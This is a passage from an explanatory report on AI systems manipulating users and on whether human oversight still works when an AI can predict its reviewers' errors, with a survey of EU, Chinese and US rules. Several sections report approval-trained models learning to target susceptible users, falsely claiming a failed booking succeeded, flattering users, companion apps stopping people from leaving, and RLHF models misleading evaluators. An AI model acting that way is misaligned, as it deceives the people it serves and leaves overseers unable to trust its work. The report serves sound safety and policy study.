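| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and list of techniques | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, which still leaves a wide gap.)

Giving the adviser a list of techniques didn't increase the harm, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. For purchases, 28.9% of people whose adviser had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose adviser didn't. Most people still described both advisers as helpful. As in the DeepMind study, the adviser's goal seems to have mattered more than explicit instructions on tactics.

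It's hard to tell whether the advisers exploited individual weaknesses. All three received the participant's scores on a short personality test, and the manipulative ones had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that went with those traits. But the researchers didn't test a manipulative adviser without the scores, so it's unclear whether the scores helped. The adviser with the list changed its tactics depending on the topic, trying to make people feel good in 45.8% of its replies about emotional problems and 29.8% of those about purchases. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful purchase, but that could happen even if the adviser treated everyone alike, because the same tactic can work better on some people than on others.

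Participants had no money of their own at stake, which may have made them easier to sway. But the study excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been more susceptible.

### How approval can teach manipulation

A company can also end up with a manipulative system without wanting one. Many chatbots let users approve or disapprove of a reply, and a developer can use these ratings as the reward in training. But users usually rate a reply before they find out whether the advice was good, and they can't give a system a lower rating for something they don't know it did.

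Training on these ratings can also reward a system for telling users apart. Suppose that 980 out of 1,000 users approve of honest advice 60% of the time and of flattery 40% of the time. The other 20 approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time. Honest advice for everyone earns about 592 approvals, and flattery for everyone earns 410. Giving honest advice to the 980 and flattery to the 20 earns 606. The gain is small, but training will push the system towards treating the two groups differently if anything in the conversation distinguishes them.

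In an early experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on approval from simulated users, which were themselves language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users described temptations such as taking drugs and approved of being encouraged to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging them.

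The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest sensible advice.

This model did detect a weakness, but the researchers had made that easy by giving it a short description of each user, which implied that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They report that targeting also emerged when the descriptions didn't imply this, so the model may need only some clue that correlates with the ratings. Real people give less clear clues, and they may be less consistent than simulated users in what they approve of.

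The behaviour was also hard to find and remove. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. When the researchers used another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. Training on ratings from paid evaluators can cause similar problems, although the model usually has no information about the individual evaluator.

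### Flattery in everyday chatbots

Later work has found a milder version of this in widely used systems. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. People trusted the flattering models more, which gives developers little commercial reason to remove the flattery, though public complaints can provide one. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, notes that OpenAI has withdrawn updates that made its chatbot too flattering.

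A model can flatter people without detecting anything about them, by agreeing with everyone. But the amount of flattery seems to depend on what the user reveals. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which draws on posts from two Reddit forums, finds that models flatter more when a message has emotional content. The paper describes this as strategic adjustment to keep people engaged. The pattern alone can't establish a strategy, because a model that had only learned how people comfort one another might behave the same way.

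People often miss flattery from chatbots, and noticing it may not protect them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected to privacy intrusions and obvious commercial bias, but often took flattery and politeness for normal chatbot behaviour. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, found that participants who recognised flattery still felt drawn in by it.

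### Friendly models and sad users

Developers often want chatbots to sound friendly, but training them to do so can also make them agree with users' false beliefs. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 real chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

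The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the paper's example, a user writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a curt style. The curt models' error rates mostly stayed about the same or fell. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

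These models do treat people in a vulnerable state differently. But the users stated their sadness in words, so the models didn't have to read it from faces or voices, a skill AI still lacks. Their training also didn't reward them for taking advantage of sad people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the behavior from people, who often soften the truth for a struggling friend. Even though nobody profits from it, someone who is already unhappy can still get bad medical advice.

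### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Five of the apps responded to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

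The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| It has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
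| It protests that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| It says it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer. "One more thing" made them curious, and the other replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. The replies had the same effect whether people had chatted for five minutes or fifteen before saying goodbye, so these tactics don't seem to need an established relationship.

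In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they were using the app. The arm-grabbing and needy replies made them more inclined to quit, to warn others and to hold the company legally responsible. The most effective tactic, "one more thing", had no such effect. In an interview in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing this tactic. A 2026 talk abstract from the HBS AI Institute reports that curiosity is less effective at keeping people from leaving when they perceive an intention to manipulate them.

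None of this required knowledge of the individual. The apps had only four messages from a new user, and the experiment assigned replies at random. The system only has to recognise when someone is saying goodbye and then appeal to the curiosity and good manners that most people have.

The audit doesn't show which of the two routes led the apps to do this. A company may have instructed its chatbots to keep people from leaving, or the chatbots may have learned to do so through training for longer conversations. Some characters may also do it because of how users wrote them. Character.ai, for example, hosts millions of user-created characters.

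### What users gain

Emotionally responsive chatbots can also help people. In research that preceded De Freitas and colleagues' farewell study, talking to an AI companion made people less lonely, largely because they felt heard. Flourish's record suggests that an app can offer company without trying to keep people who want to leave. Sabour and colleagues' neutral adviser moved people to the best option more than twice as often as to a harmful one on emotional problems, but on purchases it moved almost as many people to a harmful option as to the best one, even though it was meant to help.

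Making chatbots ignore emotion isn't an attractive solution, because a chatbot that ignored sadness would probably be a worse companion. *Position* distinguishes supporting someone's feelings from endorsing their beliefs, and argues that training on approval blurs the two. It cites reports of conversations in which frightened users described beliefs increasingly detached from reality, and the chatbot kept affirming those beliefs when it should have encouraged the users to check them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist contradicting a client, but it is still unknown whether this would keep a model both kind and accurate.

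## What happens to oversight when an AI can predict its overseers?

If an AI system learns what its overseers tend to overlook, more of its bad work gets through, and their approval becomes weaker evidence that the work is good. The argument for this is strong, but the best-known experiment on it supports less than it first seemed to. Building systems that know little about people could reduce this problem, but it would also make it hard for those systems to learn what people want.

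### What an approval is worth

Suppose the phone company uses an AI system to propose changes to its billing software, and an engineer reviews each one. Only one proposal in ten is good. The engineer passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 proposals, she therefore passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 180 of the 900 bad ones:

P(good | approved) = 90 / (90 + 180) ≈ 33%

Her approval more than triples the chance that a proposal is good. Now suppose the system has learned what this engineer misses, and she passes 80% of the bad proposals, which is 720 of them:

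P(good | approved) = 90 / (90 + 720) ≈ 11%

That is barely better than the 10% for unreviewed proposals. Her approval used to multiply the odds that a proposal was good by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), and now it multiplies them by about 1.1.

The engineer used to approve 27% of proposals and now approves 81%, so the company could easily conclude that the system has improved, even though it produces as many bad proposals as before. To discover this, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on her judgement, such as the number of wrong bills a month later.

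### Studying for the exam

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argue that knowledge of people makes an AI system harder to check. They distinguish what people want after careful reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they got it, such as approving whatever looks good in the time available. A system that models human approval learns about these procedures, which can give wrong answers.

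"Thoughts on Human Models" gives the example of an advanced AI that designs a public transport network for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and statistics. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system couldn't have tailored it to win people's approval. If it also knows what people approve of, the design may look good only because the system knows what planners find convincing. This matters most when a convincing bad design is easier to produce than a good one.

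Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's mark is a fairly good guide to how much they know if they have studied the subject. But if they have only studied past papers, the mark shows how good they are at passing exams, and the higher it is, the less reliable it is as a guide to their knowledge.

They also worry about programming errors. They argue that a system with an accurate model of people is "close" to one that uses the model to manipulate people, so a small fault could do more damage. One reader objected that a police force might train a simple program to predict which crimes its detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that this program was close to planning the perfect crime. The objection is fair for a program that only outputs a number for somebody to read, but weaker for a system that chooses its own actions and is rewarded for how people react to them.

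Leaving out the model of people doesn't remove the problem completely. If developers reject every flawed design and rebuild the system until one passes, they select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider the pressure weaker than that from training, because training adjusts a system far more often than developers rebuild it.

### Random errors and predictable errors

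The harm a reviewer's errors do in training depends largely on whether the system can predict them. Suppose the phone company trains its system on the engineer's approvals. If her mistakes are random, any bad proposal has a 20% chance of passing and any good one has a 90% chance, so the system gets the most approval by writing good proposals.

But suppose she approves every bad proposal about one old part of the software, which she doesn't understand, and rejects all other bad proposals. She might still approve 20% of bad proposals overall. A bad proposal about the old software has a 100% chance of approval, compared with 90% for a good one, so training will push the system towards bad proposals of that kind.

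*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) applies this reasoning to plans for AI agents to do safety research. It predicts that the agents' mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that different agents will make similar mistakes, because they share training data and methods and may be copies of one model.

Similar mistakes are a problem because a second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. If a second engineer reviews the billing proposals and makes her own, unrelated mistakes at the same rates, both engineers pass 81 of the good proposals and 36 of the bad ones, so 69% of the proposals that pass are good. If she makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 33%. According to the forum version of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, existing methods of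 supervising advanced AI have no good way to combine evidence that is correlated like this.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* analyses the same difficulty in debate, a method in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person helps settle the dispute. The paper requires debate to be safe despite both random and systematic errors by the person. Repeating the question removes only the random errors.

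A system can exploit a reviewer's error without modeling the reviewer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one where a simulated robot came closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to look as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't. The evaluators saw it from only one angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

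### An experiment and its critics

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test on language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two small models by reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to resemble human approval. One read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People then judged the models' work from before and after training.

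For the question task, the researchers tried two rewards, one from a model that imitated people's ratings of such arguments and one from a model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two very simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only a few simple tests.

The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the work came from before or after training. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a good deal:

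| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't putting in less effort. The wrong answers had become more coherent, and the wrong programs harder to check. When the researchers based the reward on the correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

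Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary training, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and found that the model received only the beginning of each story, which they estimate made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer. The model that gave the rewards didn't see the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to be right, and the reward could only favour answers that sounded right.

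The critics then repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Guessing would score 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to 50%, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on both the missing text and the older model or other details.

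The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues checked only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They found that the training also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but doubted that this explained most of the effect on programs.

The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who say that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to read a long source. This is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim, because the experiment suggests that training on approval can make a system more convincing without making it more accurate if nobody giving approval can check the facts. It doesn't show that this usually happens when the people or programs giving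 approval can check them.

Both sides accept the general worry. Chandna and colleagues write that training on approval clearly creates an incentive to mislead and that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when the ratings come from paid evaluators.

Nobody has measured how convincing the corrected system is when it's wrong. This matters because a system can become more accurate while its reviewers become less useful. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of right answers. Before training, the system is right half the time and reviewers accept 47% of its wrong answers, as in the second row of the table. Approved answers are then right 66% of the time, 16 points better than unreviewed ones. After training, the system is right 72% of the time, but reviewers accept 70% of its wrong answers. Approved answers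 are now right 77% of the time, only 5 points better than unreviewed ones. The company gets better answers, but review gives it much less protection against wrong ones.

### Reporting what people would believe

An overseer could ask the system whether something is wrong. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions honestly. They imagine an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. The AI then carries out the series whose forecast looks best to people. But some actions would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fact that the diamond is gone, and the owner wants to get that fact out of it.

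The natural approach is to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers can train it on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the simple cases. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into words. The "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the person would be fooled, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

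Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, the direct translator matches 980 of their labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that even if the labels contain no mistakes, the training rewards telling people what they think is true as much as telling them the truth.

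Christiano and colleagues consider having one person set up confusing situations in the vault and label them with what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that imitates an extremely careful observer, who considers everything another person might have thought of, could get them all right and still fail on plans that no person could understand. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest on the problem, discusses favouring reporters whose answers vary more, but also describes how a reporter that imitates people could satisfy that requirement.

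These thought experiments don't show that any existing system behaves like a human simulator. The researchers look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, including cases that might arise only with much more capable AI. Present models are also poor at forecasting individuals, but a human simulator would only have to predict what people in general conclude from a given piece of evidence, and human writing contains a great deal of information about that.

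### Can developers leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant would like more research on AI that is useful without modelling people. For example, an AI that learns in computer-generated worlds seems much less likely to develop a model of people than one trained on human writing and video. They acknowledge that this would be difficult. A system that knows nothing about people may not understand what they ask for, and even a set of puzzles contains some information about its designer.

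It is too late to keep most current systems from learning about people, because language models do so from the text they train on, as Andreas's toy encyclopedia illustrates. An AI company could still withhold some information, such as the past decisions of the particular people who will check a model's work. The model would then know about reviewers in general but have less chance to learn the habits of its own reviewers.

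Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Garrabrant in a public discussion that oversight teaches a system about people. The system learns what its overseers accept, and learns more if they judge its reasoning as well as its results. Keeping a system ignorant of people would therefore mean giving up much of the oversight that could make it safe. Shah thinks the system's task matters more than the source of the feedback. An AI that does physics can learn very little about people from feedback on its results, while an AI that sells phone contracts has to know about people however its developers train it. He would encourage using AI for physics and engineering over sales and marketing, but would put most of the research effort into better oversight.

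Shah also argued that keeping a vastly more capable system ignorant about people would not protect them. If it had goals of its own, it would have reason to learn about them and could do so quickly.

In the same discussion, Garrabrant gave what he now considers a stronger reason to keep AI systems from modelling people. Researchers may one day be able to inspect a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether it is thinking about people in order to help them or to manipulate them. On this view, a ban on modelling people would be useful mainly because inspectors could enforce it. The ban could not cover an assistant that has to understand its user.

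### Telling goals from mistakes

There is another reason for an AI to model people's weaknesses, which is that it can't work out what they want without doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two hidden things:

behaviour = planner(goal)

The goal describes how much the person values each outcome. The planner is everything that turns the goal into actions, including skill, habits, forgetfulness and bias, and an observer sees only the actions.

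A customer who keeps paying for a television package may want it, or she may keep forgetting to cancel. Each explanation combines a goal with a planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions, and both lead to the same payments. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. More data on behaviour doesn't help, because their proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

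When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By this measure, two explanations of human behaviour are about as short as any can be. One is that people always want to do exactly what they do, so nobody ever makes a mistake. The other is that people want nothing and just behave as they do.

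Simplicity can't even settle whether someone wants a thing or its opposite. For any planner p and goal R, define a reversed planner, −p, that does with each goal what p would do with the opposite goal. Then:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who wants to win and plays fairly well behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and is bad at losing. The second explanation is only slightly longer, since it adds two reversals, one of the player's goal and one of how well the player pursues it.

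The result depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would consider sensible is much longer than the silly ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies.

People work out one another's goals and often agree about them, so they must be relying on beliefs that go beyond what they observe. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that a customer who sets a reminder to cancel and then misses it had wanted to cancel. An AI needs such assumptions too, and they amount to a theory of which actions count as mistakes.

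The most serious difficulty for the proposal to leave people out is that an assistant needs to know about its user's weaknesses to help her. If it doesn't know that she is forgetful and treats everything she does as deliberate, it will help her keep a package she doesn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann's framework also gives a way to describe how an AI could misuse this knowledge. An AI may be manipulating someone when it pushes them into situations where their actions serve their own goals very badly.

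### Using forecasts of mistakes to help reviewers

Information about reviewers' errors can also improve oversight. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) starts from the robot that only seemed to grasp an object. An evaluator who approves of the clip believes the robot is holding the object. If the training system models that belief, it can treat the approval as evidence that the evaluator wants the object grasped, not that they like what the robot is really doing. The work is theoretical, and the method requires a good model of the evaluator's beliefs.

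Developers can also measure how often a judge is wrong and correct the rewards to account for its errors. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for an AI that judges whether another AI has completed a task on a computer. The paper finds wrong approvals particularly harmful because they reward failure, while wrong rejections mostly slow learning down.

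The billing example shows how such a correction can work, and how it can fail. The engineer passes 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, so the company can convert her decisions into a fairer reward:

corrected reward = (approval − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

Here approval is 1 if she passes a proposal and 0 if she doesn't. Over many proposals, good ones average a corrected reward of 1 and bad ones average 0. But if the system shifts towards the kinds of bad proposal she misses, so that she passes 80% of bad proposals, they average (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.86, almost as much as good ones. The company would have to keep measuring her error rate on the system's latest proposals, using some check other than her own judgement.

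*Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell good from bad from how lenient they are. The usual measure of the first is d′, calculated from the share of good items and the share of bad items that the person passes:

d′ = z(share of good passed) − z(share of bad passed)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The engineer's d′ starts at about 2.1 and falls to 0.4 once the system has learned what she misses. If she had only become more lenient, she would have passed more good and bad proposals alike, and her d′ would have stayed about the same. A company that sees approvals rising could therefore measure her d′ on a sample of proposals whose quality it already knows, to find out whether she has relaxed her standards or become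 worse at telling good proposals from bad ones.

The most direct use of such forecasts is to decide what to recheck. Suppose reviewers have approved 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and the company can recheck 100. Choosing them at random would catch about 5 faults. If a model of reviewers' errors could pick out the 100 riskiest changes, and these contained 40% of the faults, rechecking them would catch 20. The chess research makes this plausible, since the difficulty of a position alone predicted players' blunders fairly well. The company should keep the forecasts away from the system it is checking, because they would also show which faulty changes reviewers are most likely to miss.

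Help from AI can also cause new errors. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts rate teaching videos with and without ratings from a panel of three AI agents. With the panel, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. The researchers also planted errors in the panel's output. The experts trusted these less than the correct ratings, but the errors still misled them 14% to 17% of the time, depending on how the study defined the right answer.

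An assistant can also predict a person's errors and choose what to show them accordingly. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who judges a patient's risk from up to three tests. The first test is the most informative, but the doctor relies on it far too much. The doctor understands the second perfectly and slightly overrates the third. The table gives the average squared error of the doctor's predictions.

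| Tests the assistant shows | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2525 |
| Only the second and third | 0.0925 |

An assistant that ignored the doctor's misunderstanding would show all three tests, and the doctor's predictions would be worse than with no tests. An assistant that models the doctor would leave out the best test, which is better for one patient but not necessarily for a hundred. If the doctor learns a test's true importance after using it once, showing all three tests brings the error down to zero from the second patient on, while leaving out the best test keeps it at 0.09 for every patient. Showing all three therefore gives a lower total error once there are at least three patients.

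Noti and colleagues point out that there is no formal distinction between simplifying a problem for someone and manipulating them, since in both cases the assistant adapts to the person's limits by giving them less information. This matters for oversight even if the aim is to help. A doctor who never sees a test can't learn to use it or notice if the assistant is wrong about it.

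## What rules and safeguards apply, and do they fit the risk?

An assistant that hides a confusing test from a doctor and a seller who hides a price rise from a customer both use what they know about a person's limits. A law against manipulation has to distinguish between them. The EU does this mainly by the amount of harm that results, China lists forbidden conduct for companion apps, and American states have mostly required notices. The European rules are strictest about reading emotions from faces and voices, which AI still does badly. The EU focuses less on what a system is optimised for, although this made a large difference in several experiments.

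### The European bans

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Three of the bans concern predicting or steering people.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting the person's behaviour is the aim or only the effect, so it might cover a chatbot that learned to manipulate from users' ratings even if nobody at the company intended it to. Lawyers could still argue about the word "purposefully".

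Another ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of systems that target older people with deceptive offers and scams. The Independent mentions hidden design tricks that push users into substantial financial commitments.

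These two bans work better against fraud than against ordinary selling. A customer who forgets to cancel her television package for four months loses €60, which few courts would call significant harm. If 100,000 customers do the same, the company gains €6 million. The ban on manipulation mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up the losses, but might not succeed. The list of vulnerabilities also leaves out loneliness, sadness and forgetfulness, even though chatbots trained to be warm made more errors with sad users. Consumer law still forbids misleading and aggressive selling, with or without AI.

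The third ban forbids AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines on the bans, which don't bind the courts, apply this one to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions and voice patterns, and cover recruitment and probation as well as ordinary employment, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. An employer in the EU therefore can't score call-centre agents on the anger in their voices or rank applicants by the emotions in their faces.

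### What the emotion ban leaves out

The ban protects the agent on a phone call but not the caller, who is neither at work nor at school. The company must still tell the caller that it is using emotion recognition. This duty has applied since August 2026, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the EU did not delay the Act's transparency rules when it postponed others. Emotion recognition that the Act allows also counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as documentation, testing and human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027.

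The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, and the words in a transcript aren't biometric. A company can therefore avoid the rules on emotion recognition by analysing a caller's words instead of her voice. This definition fits the technology badly, because language models judge emotions far better from written descriptions than from voices.

The ban's limits are also unclear. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness. They also exclude the mere detection of an obvious expression, such as a raised voice, unless the software uses it to infer an emotion. An employer could therefore claim that its software only detects raised voices. When Dutch regulators consulted the public, respondents could not tell whether the ban covers software that detects stress or fatigue in employees' faces, according to BABL AI's *Dutch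 Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*.

Police use remains legal. The European Parliament had proposed an unconditional ban on inferring emotions in law enforcement, but the final Act doesn't include one. According to PYMNTS, the legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar argues in a paper that the Act therefore provides less protection than Parliament wanted.

### The 2026 amendment

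The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the three bans and added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. The new bans cover AI that generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland have opened formal investigations into sexualised images, such as those made with X's chatbot Grok. These investigations don't concern manipulation or emotion recognition.

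The new bans work differently from the ban on manipulation, and their approach could be useful elsewhere. A company can break them without intending its system to produce such images, if the system does so foreseeably and reproducibly and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A regulator doesn't have to find someone who suffered significant harm.

A similar rule would make manipulative companion apps much easier to regulate. An inspector could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test and show that the result is reproducible. Under the existing ban, the inspector would have to show that a user who stayed an extra minute or two was likely to suffer significant harm.

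### China's rules on companion apps

China's rules for companion apps, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, and they may not cater to users excessively or make them emotionally dependent. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation. This rules out the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

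Providers must not offer minors virtual partners or family members. They must carry out a safety assessment before launching a service, and app stores must check for one. The rules exclude customer service, so a phone company's chatbot could still use the forbidden tactics unless another law prevents it.

The fines are small for a large company. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for defining key concepts loosely and identifying vulnerable people by a single standard. They recommend also considering users' mental condition.

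The rules also require providers to detect users' emotions. If a user shows extreme emotion, the provider must respond with calming messages and encourage the person to seek help. If the user's life seems to be in danger, it must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Real danger is rare, so most alarms would be false, as with the call centre's anger detector. If one conversation in 1,000 involves real danger, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its alarms are correct. A false alarm does little harm if the chatbot only mentions a helpline, but it exposes a private conversation if the company phones the user's mother.

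### American states and personal prices

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a person and to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California has had similar rules since January 2026, with extra protections for minors. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the two states' laws with draft Chinese rules. According to the paper, the American approach lets users decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as self-harm, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to shape the product.

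Pricing rules differ in the same way. Since November 2025, New York has required sellers to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price. China's 2022 rules on algorithms forbid unreasonable price differences based on consumers' preferences and buying habits, according to the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

New York's notice may prompt some customers to compare prices elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a company from charging forgetful people more. The Chinese rule could stop this, but someone has to decide which price differences are unreasonable. One possible test, based on Bar-Gill's objection, is whether a company charges people more because of a cognitive bias. This would be hard to apply, because an algorithm can learn which customers will pay more without recording why.

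### What AI companies test for

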